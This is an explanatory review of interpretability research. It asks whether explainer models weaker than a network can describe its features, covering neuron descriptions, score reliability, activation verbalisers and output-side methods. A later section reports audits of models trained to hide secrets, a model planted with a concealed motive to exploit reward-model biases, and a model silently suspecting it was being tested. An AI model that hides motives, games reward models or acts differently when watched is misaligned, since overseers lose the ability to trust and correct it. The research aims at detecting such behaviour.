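Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, write 50 descriptions of each neuron in a sample of 2,000, using a different selection of strongly activating passages each time. They scored the descriptions by simulation, kept the best one for each neuron, and trained GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions like those. The trained model then wrote 25 descriptions of each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers put the best ones in a public database. Finally, they used descriptions of 8,000 neurons from the database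 to train a second explainer, itself a copy of Llama 3.1 8B.

Repeated attempts help because one explainer's descriptions of the same neuron vary so much. GPT-4o-mini's five published attempts at one neuron scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The worst described "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", while the best listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", which all contain "ab". GPT-4o-mini was clearly able to find the pattern, but most of its attempts missed it, so a single attempt would probably have made it look incapable.

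Choi and colleagues found that the best score out of k attempts followed a power law that levels off, which has this form:

score(k) ≈ L − a × k^(−b)

L is the limit that the score approaches as the number of attempts grows, and the positive constants a and b set how far below L the score starts and how quickly it rises. The curve fitted to the first 25 attempts correctly predicted the scores for up to 50. The untrained GPT-4o-mini needed about 150 attempts to match the score that the trained one reached in 50. Training also raised L, so explanations of the neurons could score higher than the untrained model's limit.

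The final explainer, the trained Llama 3.1 8B, scored slightly higher than the trained GPT-4o-mini. It started as the same model it was describing, and it worked from marked passages of text without reading the network's activations directly. An explainer no stronger than its subject can therefore do well by current standards, at least on neurons. This counts against the idea that an 8B model is too small for labelling, but it doesn't refute the parity claim, because the explainer was also no weaker than its subject. Choi and colleagues didn't compare it with a large prompted model such as GPT-4o, so their results don't show how much a stronger explainer would have added.

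The researchers compared the trained GPT-4o-mini with one of their own, chosen because this person's descriptions had scored highest among four experts. The expert spent six hours describing 100 neurons. GPT-4o-mini's descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55, and GPT-4o-mini did better on 75 of the neurons. But the scorer had been trained on descriptions written by a similar model, which may have favoured GPT-4o-mini. With an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as scorer, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.38 and the expert 0.34, and GPT-4o-mini did better on 65 neurons.

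The model also had 25 attempts at each neuron, while the expert made about three. The expert could see the scores and revise the descriptions, but the comparison still partly measures effort, which favors cheap explainers. The whole database cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron, and most of that went on writing descriptions. For a fixed budget, many attempts by a small model may be better than one attempt by a large model.

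Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer may learn connections between descriptions and activations that make no sense to people, and that an explainer trained on its choices could learn to exploit them. Some of the rise in L may therefore come from the explainer adapting to the scorer rather than writing better descriptions.

### Other reasons for a flat curve

The scoring could make the curve level off even if some of the best explainers missed the pattern. The threshold view assumes that they all saw it. If a scorer makes mistakes, for example, a correct description might get 0.80 and a wrong one 0.60. An explainer that is right about 70% of features would then average 0.74, and one that is right about 80% would average 0.76. The better explainer makes a third fewer mistakes, but its average is only 0.02 higher, which is no larger than the differences Paulo and colleagues found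 between Claude and Llama 3.1 70B. They also found that a smaller scorer gives lower scores, so the scorer affects how high a description can score.

The choice of test passages can also hide differences between explainers. As with the "stop" feature, random non-activating passages seldom reveal that a description is too broad. Paulo and colleagues note that many descriptions fail to distinguish a feature from others with similar directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a harder test, with up to 50 passages where the described feature is inactive but a similar one is active. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B each write descriptions, which only the other model tests. If researchers compared weak and strong explainers on such passages, more precise descriptions would be more likely to score higher.

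The features may also have been too easy to explain. Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer passages of only 32 tokens, about a sentence or two. A feature that is active when a conclusion contradicts something several pages earlier would look random in passages that short, even to a very capable explainer. The researchers expected their method to handle such features badly, and said that longer passages would require either showing fewer passages or using a much more powerful explainer. So the experiment left out many of the features for which a more capable explainer would probably have helped most.

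If a stronger explainer did better on only the hardest 5% of features, the median score would stay the same. A quarter of Claude's descriptions scored below 0.65 on detection, and a quarter of Llama 3.1 70B's scored below 0.63, so Claude was barely ahead on the harder features too. But these figures can't show whether Claude was better at describing rare and very difficult features, which could be among the most important in a network.

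Finally, researchers may not have used the best prompts for the stronger models. Paulo and colleagues say that Claude might have done better if they had optimised the prompts for it. Choi and colleagues found that marking the active words in a passage worked better than listing every token with its activation, which was the 2023 format. One worked example was better than several, and asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, they think because it made the explainer's attempts too similar to each other. These results come from GPT-4o-mini, and a model that is better at reasoning might benefit from the same instructions.

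The examples that the explainer sees can matter even more. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that is active on text about food, often leftovers. With the most strongly activating passages, the explainer described the feature correctly and scored 0.89 on detection. With passages from the whole range of activations, it wrote about prepositions and articles and scored 0.54. For another feature, active on "buffer" but also on "buff" and "Buffy", it scored 0.93 with the wider range and 0.74 with the strongest passages. For both features, changing the examples changed the score by more than the average gain from using a model nearly nine times larger.

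### How much the explainer changes the score

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much scores depend on choices like these. They described SAE features of two networks, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one thing at a time: the text corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer, or the wording of the description. The explainers were Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini Flash did all the scoring. In addition to simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used a purity score, which is high when a feature's strongest activations all belong to the concept in its description.

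They then asked whether each feature kept its score when something changed. Their measure is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance between features reflects lasting differences, such as one feature always being easier to describe than another. The variance within features comes from the same feature getting different scores under different conditions. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and one near 0 means that a feature's score in one condition tells you almost nothing about its score in another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues count 0.75 or more as good and less than 0.5 as poor. In each cell, the figure for Pythia-160M comes before the one for Apertus-8B:

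| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |

Changing the explainer affected the results much less than drawing a new random sample from the same corpus, on every score except fuzzing. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the total variance. Fuzzing was unreliable whatever changed, including when a description was reworded without changing its meaning.

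Some of the variation in scores between corpora may be real, since a feature that is active on computer code could be harder to recognise in Wikipedia articles. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, two large collections that both contain general web text. Van der Ben and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the variation is noise.

Average scores were steadier, because noise in individual features tends to cancel out. If three features score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on one draw and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on the next, the average is 0.7 both times, although the best and worst features have changed places. So Paulo and colleagues' medians, which cover hundreds of features for the three models, can show that one explainer is better overall, but they are less useful for identifying which features the weaker explainer got wrong.

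That is a problem for anyone testing the parity claim, because the claim predicts failures on particular features. Averaging over several draws would help. With an ICC of 0.18 for a single draw, the standard formula for repeated measurements shows that detection scores would need 14 draws to reach a reliability of 0.75. With Apertus-8B's ICC of 0.07, they would need about 40. Without this averaging, a feature the weaker explainer seems unable to explain may just have scored low by chance.

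The choice of explainer may still matter despite these results. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini are both inexpensive general-purpose models, and a much weaker or stronger explainer might have changed the scores far more. The samples were also small, with 100 to 267 features in each condition.

### Explainers below their subjects

Almost all the evidence for a flat curve comes from explainers at least as capable as the networks they described. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini are far more capable than Pythia-160M, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B were probably well ahead of Gemma 2 9B. The closest case to a weaker explainer is Llama 3.1 8B describing Gemma 2 9B, but a difference of one billion parameters is weak evidence of which model is more capable.

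A real test would be to have Llama 3.1 8B explain the features of a 70B network. The threshold view predicts that Llama would do about as well as it did on Gemma 2 9B, provided the features came from an equally good SAE. The parity claim predicts that Llama would do worse, especially on features behind abilities it lacks.

The top of the curve also needs retesting, because the strongest explainer in these comparisons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is from 2024. If a much newer model scored well above 0.75 on the same features, the levelling off would look like a coincidence of which models were chosen. If it scored the same, researchers would still need harder test passages to tell whether the descriptions or the scoring had reached a limit. At Paulo and colleagues' prices for Llama 3.1 70B, describing 500 features and scoring them by fuzzing and detection costs less than $10, so even a far more expensive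 explainer would be affordable.

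## The view that access to the network matters more than capability

The explainers in those experiments saw passages of text, with marks or numbers showing where a component was active, but never read the network's activations directly. According to the access view, an explainer does better when it takes the activations as input, and better still when it shares the subject network's internal representations. A model that explains itself shares them completely, and researchers call the resulting advantage privileged access. If the view is right, a small model that represents things as the subject does can explain the subject better than a much more capable model that doesn't.

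If access matters more than capability, that would count only partly against the claim that an explainer must be at least as capable as the network it explains. Greater capability would not be enough, but the explainer with the most privileged access is a copy of the network, which is exactly as capable as the original. Strong networks would then always have a capable explainer, though people would have to trust a copy of the network they were inspecting.

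### How an activation verbaliser works

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before its first layer. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to accept an activation in place of an embedding. Its prompt might be "What does X mean at layer 12?", with the activation replacing the embedding of X. The verbaliser answers in words.

This works directly only if the two lists are the same length. Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096 numbers per token and Llama 3.1 70B uses 8,192, so the larger model can't take the smaller one's activations unchanged. The usual solution is a learned projection, which computes each number in the new list as a weighted sum of the numbers in the old one. For example, a projection from two numbers to three could turn (2, 1) into (2, 1, 3) by copying both numbers and adding their sum. A projection from 4,096 numbers to 8,192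 has about 34 million weights, which are learned in training.

The projection also has to translate between the two networks' representations. Both networks may have a direction for city names, but nothing in their training makes that direction the same in both, so the same list of numbers can represent different things in each.

Researchers train the verbaliser on pairs of activations and correct descriptions, adjusting the verbaliser and any projection to make the correct description more likely. Li and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B without this training by inserting features into it and asking it to define the "word" it had received. They tried five strengths for each feature and kept the best answer, but the descriptions scored only 40.1 out of 100 for agreement with existing labels. After training, the same model scored 76.2.

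### An 8B explainer against a 70B one

Li and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 8B as the subject network and trained several models to describe its SAE features, using labels from Neuronpedia. They kept back 1,550 features for testing and had GPT-4.1-mini judge how well each new description matched the feature's label. They also computed explanation scores by simulation, both for these features and for full activations, meaning everything the network computes for a token at one layer. The explainers had trained only on features, so full activations tested whether their skill carried over to something new. All scores are out of 100:

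| Explainer | Match with labels | Simulation, features | Simulation, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |

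The 70B model is far more capable than the 8B one, but it did much worse on full activations. Even its better version scored below a simple rule that finds the most similar feature in the training set and copies its label.

Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with the same architecture as the subject and similar training, explained the subject as well as the subject explained itself. Li and colleagues ran the models on the same text and found a 94% correlation between the activity of the subject's features in Llama 3 8B and in the subject. The correlation was 89% for the Instruct model, 54% for the 70B model after projection, and 0.1% for Qwen3-8B. Explainers with more similar activations generally wrote better descriptions. Qwen's near-zero correlation probably reflects the lack of a translation between the two models' activations more than a lack of shared concepts, since Qwen came within six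 points of the subject on matching labels after training.

The two 70B results also suggest that translation was the main difficulty. For the pre-trained version, the researchers first adjusted the projection on ordinary text to bring the 8B model's projected activations as close as possible to those of the 70B model. This raised the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8 without making the 70B model more capable.

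The random projection was also at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues trained the 70B model with LoRA, which saves compute by restricting how training can change each matrix, including the projection. The projection may therefore have stayed close to random. LoRA didn't hurt the 8B model's scores, but that model needed no projection. The fairer comparison is with the 70B model that had a pre-trained projection, which equalled the 8B model in simulation on features, 45.2 to 45.1. Shared representations clearly mattered more than size only on full activations.

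They also reduced the amount of training needed. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, or 0.8% of the training set, the 8B model reached 71% of its final score for matching labels, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own. An explainer from another family has to learn both the translation and the task from the same examples, so it may catch up given enough examples.

An explainer can do somewhat better than whatever wrote its training labels. The 8B model's descriptions scored slightly higher in simulation than the Neuronpedia labels, which scored 43.3. Many of those labels are wrong, and a model that learns the general relation between features and descriptions needn't copy every mistake. One feature is active on phrases such as "rather than". Its label mentioned technical terms and algorithmic processes, but the trained explainer wrote "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas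 or concepts". When the researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge had given zero, they attributed about 44% of the failures to poor labels and about 27% to the explainer.

### Predicting interventions

Li and colleagues also trained explainers to predict how a network's answers would change. In one task, the network reads "Paris is the capital of" and picks from a short list of countries. The researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer has to predict whether the answer changes and what it becomes. In another, the network answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer has to predict the answer without the hint. These are the percentages of predictions that were exactly right:

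| Subject | Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

Each network was the best predictor of itself. Llama explained itself better than Qwen did, even though Qwen was the stronger explainer overall. Without training, both models were right less than 10% of the time.

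However, little of this advantage came from reading activations. In the hint task, the explainer sees only text. In the other task, a version of Qwen trained without the inserted activation still predicted Qwen correctly 59.9% of the time, while Llama managed only 54.1% with the activation. The advantage comes more from the copy behaving like the original, which it can often predict by working out how it would answer the question itself.

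None of these experiments used an explainer much weaker than its subject. The closest case is Llama 3.1 8B describing features of Gemma 2 9B. It scored 34.5 for matching labels, compared with 43.5 for Gemma 2 9B describing its own features and about 33 for copying the label of the most similar feature. Llama's low score could easily come from a poor translation between the two models, since Qwen3-8B also did worse than Llama at describing Llama's features, even though it is no smaller.

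Capability still mattered in the Gemma experiment. The version of Gemma that Google had trained to follow instructions scored 57.1, nearly 14 points more than the original, although its activations had probably drifted slightly away from the subject's. This gain exceeded the 9-point gap between Gemma and Llama.

### A 4B explainer for a 34B network

If translation is the main difficulty, training the translation step separately should help a small model explain a large one. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tests this most directly. The researchers take one activation from a network that has read up to 64 tokens of text. An adapter, a more elaborate kind of projection with about 241 million parameters, turns the activation into 64 lists of numbers that take the place of words in the explainer's prompt.

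Training has two stages. In the first, which uses about 357,000 examples, the explainer stays fixed while the adapter learns to present activations so that the explainer can reproduce the original text. In the second, the adapter and explainer train together on about 950,000 questions and answers about the texts, such as "What country is this place located in?" The explainer never receives the text itself.

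The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to read four larger or equally large networks. In the table, a lower validation loss means that the explainer gave the correct answers a higher probability, and a higher BERTScore means that its own answers were closer in meaning to the correct ones:

| Subject network | Validation loss | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.68 | 0.354 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.64 | 0.369 |
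| Gemma 3 12B | 1.66 | 0.355 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 1.58 | 0.377 |

The 4B explainer did best on Yi, the 34B network, which is more than eight times its size. If networks were always harder to explain the larger they were relative to the explainer, Yi should have been the hardest of the four.

The researchers also varied the explainer while keeping Llama 3.1 8B as the subject. Validation loss fell from 1.92 with a 0.6B explainer to 1.64 with 4B, 1.56 with 8B and 1.51 with 14B, which means the typical probability the explainer gave each correct token rose from about 15% to 22%. The paper's text describes the 8B explainer's answers as worse than the 4B explainer's, but in its table the 8B explainer is ahead on three of four measures and almost level on the other.

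Capability helped, but not in the way the parity claim suggests, with no abrupt change when the explainer reached the size of its subject. Each doubling of the explainer's size reduced the loss by about 0.10 between 0.6B and 4B, 0.08 between 4B and 8B, and 0.07 between 8B and 14B. Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to activations, because larger models are better at predicting text of any kind.

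Privileged access made only a small difference. When Llama 3.1 8B explained itself, its BERTScore was 0.010 higher than Qwen3-4B's, and its answers were closer in meaning to the correct ones on 51.5% of the test questions. There was no clear difference for Gemma 3 4B. Gemma 3 12B had a validation loss of 1.60 when it explained itself, compared with 1.66 when the 4B explainer explained it, and the 4B explainer took less than half the computing time to train. Models explaining themselves had the most consistent advantage on questions about specific facts, where small translation errors matter most.

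These gaps are much smaller than the one Li and colleagues found between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on full activations. The separate training in translation may explain the difference, but the tasks in the two projects also differed.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to explain one network, froze it, and trained only a new adapter for a second network. When the second network was Llama 3.1 8B, the BERTScore was 0.346, compared with 0.369 when they trained both the explainer and the adapter for Llama. When the second network was Qwen3-4B itself, freezing the explainer did not lower the score. People might therefore be able to keep using an explainer they already trust for newer networks, although they would still have to check each new adapter.

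However, the explanations were often wrong. Two judge models each graded fifty answers per task from 0 to 5. On factual questions, 64–70% of answers scored at least 3 for topic, but only 24–30% did for detail. For one-sentence summaries, 8–16% scored at least 3 for topic and 4–6% for detail. In one case, the text reported that Syria had pulled its security forces out of several places in Lebanon, but the explainer wrote that Lebanese forces were moving into a refugee camp.

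The tasks were also easy to understand, since they were about the content of short texts that a 4B model could have read for itself. A larger network may keep a clearer record of what it has read, which would make its activations easier to explain on these tasks. The tasks didn't test the harder problem of whether a small explainer can follow what a larger network works out from a text.

### Explainers that start as copies

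Some activation verbalisers avoid the question of size because the explainer begins as a copy of the subject network. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of four models to answer questions about activations. The training set consisted of about a million examples, divided among questions about instructions the network had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words before or after the point where the activation came from. Training took about 10 GPU-hours for an 8B model and 90 for a 70B one.

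Their method adds the activation to what the oracle has already computed for a placeholder token:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and v is the activation it has to explain. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h gives it the same length as h, so researchers don't have to search for the right strength each time, as they had to with untrained models.

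Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on networks that other researchers had trained to hide information. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that inspected the network's internals. For a 70B Llama model that followed coded instructions without revealing them, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles had trained only on the original networks, not on these modified versions. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, though, a method that didn't inspect the internals beat the oracle. The best method of that kind had the network complete a sentence such as "The secret is".

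An oracle can train only on questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove this limit by adding a second model. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a written description, and the reconstructor turns the description into a new activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small, so nobody has to supply a correct description. (Whether a good reconstruction makes the description true is a separate question.)

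Both models start as copies of the subject, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Copies without any preparation produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries of text by Claude Opus 4.5. They measured progress with this quantity:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

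The score is 0 if the descriptions don't help and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. It usually reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training, and the finished pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic used the method to inspect Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before any plausible clue appeared in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

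They also looked for signs that the network suspected it was being tested but did not write this. On ten of sixteen evaluations, the descriptions indicated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten, the network's output never mentioned it. In ordinary coding sessions the figure was 4%, and it came from two conversations about designing evaluations.

A more controlled test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had included fake documents in its training data about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the reward models that companies use to train AI systems. They had then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the cause of the model's behaviour.

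Agents with the verbaliser could do this without seeing any training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. The verbaliser was less useful for listing individual biases. Agents that could search all the training data also succeeded more often with the verbaliser. It didn't help when they could search only the collection containing the fake documents, because they often found those almost immediately without it.

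Because the verbaliser started as a copy of the network it explained, these successes are not evidence that a weaker explainer would have succeeded. They are relevant to whether a copy can be trusted. The verbaliser in the Haiku experiment came from a network trained to hide its motive, but it helped to expose that motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser may report honestly even when its subject would not, because training rewards it for describing the activation fully. The experiment is limited evidence for this, since it tested only one network, with a motive that researchers had planted.

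### Reading the activation or reporting its own knowledge

Suppose a network processes the text "the Eiffel Tower" and a verbaliser is asked which city the resulting activation refers to. If the verbaliser outputs "Paris", the activation may contain the city, or the verbaliser may have recovered only the words "Eiffel Tower" and supplied the city from its own training. In the second case, the output does not show whether the network had encoded the city.

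Karvonen and colleagues discuss a version of this objection from a 2025 workshop paper, *Do natural language descriptions of model activations convey privileged information?* According to the paper, verbalisers may succeed by "text inversion", recovering the text the network read without interpreting anything deeper. The paper tested this with networks that had learned facts about imaginary people, such as a person's favourite food. The network then read only the person's name, so recovering the text wouldn't give the answer, and a verbaliser that hadn't learned the facts couldn't supply them from its own knowledge. Any advantage the verbalisers had over chance was not statistically significant.

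Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 imaginary people and got somewhat better results. Their oracles for three publicly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The networks could answer more than 80% of such questions when asked directly. So the oracles got some information from the activations that wasn't in the text, but they missed most of what the networks could answer. Some of the missing information may not have been in the activations they received, since a simple classifier trained to read the activations was right only 25% of the time on a related set of facts.

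The objection is a particular problem for very capable explainers, because the more an explainer knows, the more questions it can answer correctly from a few recovered words. A higher score may therefore not mean that it reads activations better. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* checked for this by removing the adapter's output while keeping the trained explainer. The explainer still did fairly well on classification questions but much worse on specific facts, which shows that its answers about specific facts depended on the activation. However, those facts were all in the original text, so this check can't separate recovering the text from reading what the network knows about it.

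The wording of a question can also prompt a guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording could move scores by up to 10 points in either direction. They therefore consider unprompted descriptions stronger evidence. If a verbaliser mentions Russian without being asked about languages, the question can't have suggested it.

Unprompted descriptions still include details that come from the verbaliser. Given activations from a text about Korean historical records, one verbaliser described the text as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that didn't appear in it. The topic was right, but the verbaliser apparently added a likely detail.

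With a copy, it is even harder to tell where a description comes from, because the copy contains the same information as the subject. In the Haiku experiment, the verbaliser sometimes named the invented Oxford study, although its verbaliser training text never mentioned it. It began as a copy of a network that had already learned about the study, so it could have named the study regardless of what the activation contained. But verbalisers that read a later layer named individual biases and never mentioned reward models. This matches earlier research, which found features for reward-model bias near the middle of the network and none in later layers. Such a match would be expected if the descriptions depended on the activations and not just on information already in the copy.

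## The view that a weaker explainer can succeed by experimenting

An activation verbaliser has to work out what an activation represents, but an explainer that can run experiments can use the network for part of that work. It switches a feature on or off, has the network generate text, and describes what changed. On this view, a weaker explainer doesn't have to reproduce the computation that leads up to a feature, because it can observe the feature's effect on the output. The parity claim might still hold for input-side descriptions (what activates a feature), but output-side descriptions (what the feature changes in the output) could be much easier to write.

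The prime feature shows how this could work. A weak explainer looked at the numbers that activate it and described it as "odd numbers not ending in 5". Suppose researchers then amplify the feature while the network reads "The number 91". The network would normally mention that 91 is 7 × 13, but with the feature amplified, it writes that 91 cannot be factored. It writes the same about 15 and 48. The explainer only has to notice that every sentence says a number cannot be factored, which is the concept it missed. It helps that the sentences are false, because the network would be unlikely to write them without the intervention.

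The explainer still has to know what "factored" means, but it doesn't have to think of sorting numbers this way, because the network supplies that idea. The method therefore depends on the network putting the concept into words the explainer understands.

### Scoring a description by its effects

Paulo and colleagues call a feature an output feature if it has an easily described effect on the network's output. One example is the feature for words about reputation, whose input-side description scored badly. To get descriptions of such features, the researchers give their explainer ten prompts, each with the tokens whose probability rose most when they amplified the feature. The explainer's instructions include a worked example that lists "4" and "10" after a prompt about an inequality and "one" after "For some reason", and gives the description "numbers".

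The network then continues 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, with and without the intervention. A scorer reads each continuation and estimates how probable the description is as a statement of what the text has too much of. The intervention score is:

S = E[log p(z | i)] − E[log p(z | g)]

Here z is the description, i is a continuation written with the intervention, g is one written without it, p is the scorer's probability, and E is the average over prompts and continuations. Suppose the scorer gives the description "fruits and vegetables" a probability of 0.02 after i and 0.005 after g. The difference in natural logarithms is log 4, or about 1.39. A description unrelated to the effect should score about 0.

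A crude intervention could get a high score too easily. If amplifying a feature made the network print "apple" after every prompt, the description "fruits" would do very well, but nobody would have learned much about what the feature normally does. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength. They measure strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's next-token probabilities with the intervention, P′, and without it, P:

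D(P′ ‖ P) = Σ P′(t) × log(P′(t) / P(t))

The sum runs over every token t. If "yes" had a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, and the intervention makes both 50%, the divergence is about 0.51. For each feature, the researchers adjust the amplification until the average divergence is within about 10% of a chosen value.

The main results come from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. SAE features scored higher than features from a random, untrained SAE, especially under stronger interventions. The explainer's descriptions also scored higher than the same descriptions shuffled between features. Intervention scores correlated slightly negatively with fuzzing scores, so features with hard-to-describe inputs tended to have somewhat easier-to-describe effects.

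Llama 3.1 8B was both the explainer and the scorer, so the explainer was slightly smaller than its subject. As the experimental view predicts, it apparently described the effects of some features whose inputs the 70B model had failed to explain. But the correlation was slight. A positive score also shows only that a description fits the altered text better than the ordinary text, so the description could still be vague or incomplete.

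### Reading effects from the vocabulary

There are also cheaper ways to find out what a feature promotes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two. One of them, VocabProj, doesn't run the network on any text. A language model's last step multiplies its final activations by a matrix W, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. VocabProj applies the same step to the feature's direction v:

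w = W × LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is a standard rescaling. The explainer summarises the 50 tokens with the highest entries in w, which the feature directly promotes, and the 50 with the lowest, which it directly suppresses. The other method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature on 32 random snippets of text and gives the explainer the 20 tokens whose scores rose most and the 20 whose scores fell most.

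Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the resulting descriptions by having the network write text while they amplified the described feature, and again while they amplified each of two other features. A judge model then tried to pick the text that matched the description. For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49% of the time with input-side descriptions, compared with 55% and 57% with descriptions from two output-side methods, TokenChange and VocabProj. Guessing would have been right a third of the time.

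For the other test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used each description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A description passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average than the second five. Ordinary input-side descriptions passed for about 57% of these features. Descriptions based only on the two output-side methods passed for 53%, although the explainer was given no text that activated the feature.

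Output-side methods can also describe features that have no known activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" features, which had never been active in a public dataset, and built prompts from their output-side descriptions and token lists. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the main stream of activations that runs between layers, but only 9% of those from the layers' internal processing blocks. Most of the successful prompts contained only the marker that opens a text and one token that the feature promotes or suppresses.

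Summarising a list of words requires little ability, so a weak model might manage it. These experiments don't show that it would, because the explainer, GPT-4o mini, was probably more capable than any of the four subjects, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 8B.

### Knowing the effect but not the cause

A description of a feature's effect on the output can leave out what activates the feature. Suppose two features both make a network refuse requests. One is active on requests for help with explosives, and the other on requests that mention a rival company. Amplifying either one produces refusals, so an explainer given only the effects would describe both the same way, even though people would want to know that mentioning a rival can lead to a refusal.

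Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that makes the network write about war when amplified, although the passages that activate it are about business and finance. Both observations are needed to see that the feature promotes talk of war in settings such as trade wars and bidding wars. They also compared input-side and output-side descriptions of 100 features for which both descriptions had passed the tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output-side description was a more general version of the input-side one. For another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation.

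The natural reply is that the explainer can study both the feature's effects and the inputs that activate it. Once the amplified network has written that 91 cannot be factored, the explainer can check which numbers activate the feature. If 97 does and 91 and 121 don't, "numbers that cannot be factored" is a good description of the inputs too. Testing this takes only some division. The results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues support this approach, since knowing what a feature did helped their explainer say when it was active. When GPT-4o mini saw both activating passages and the tokens from VocabProj, its descriptions passed the input test for 67% of the Gemma features, ten points more than with passages alone.

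Another reason switching features off can be misleading is that a feature may affect the network's scores without being needed for the right answer. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a book to". The network normally scored the right name 3.73 higher than the wrong one, which makes the right name about 42 times as probable. Munigety found SAE features that were strongly active for particular names. Switching one off lowered the difference by 0.7, which made the right name only about 21 times as probable. With fifteen of these features switched off at once, the network still preferred the right name on 98% of prompts.

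The network may have several routes to the same answer and use another when one is blocked, so an explainer that relied on such tests might wrongly conclude that the features hardly matter. Munigety also found a correlation of −0.56 between how selective a feature was and how much effect it had, so the features that looked most important from their inputs tended to matter less. The study covers one small network doing one task, and it is not clear how far the result generalises.

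### States the network never enters

Amplifying a feature can also produce effects that never occur in normal use. Suppose a feature's activation never exceeds 8 on real text. A neuron in the next layer multiplies it by 0.1, subtracts 3, and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. The neuron outputs 0 for any activation up to 30, so in practice the feature never affects it. If a researcher sets the feature to 80, the neuron outputs 5. The explainer may then describe an effect that real text never causes.

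Holding the KL divergence fixed limits how much the output changes, but this only partly solves the problem, because an unnatural internal state can still produce a modest change. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who also control the divergence, acknowledge that it is hard to find a level of amplification that has an effect without being destructive. They generate text at four strengths for each prompt, so the judge can at least see effects that appear before the text becomes incoherent.

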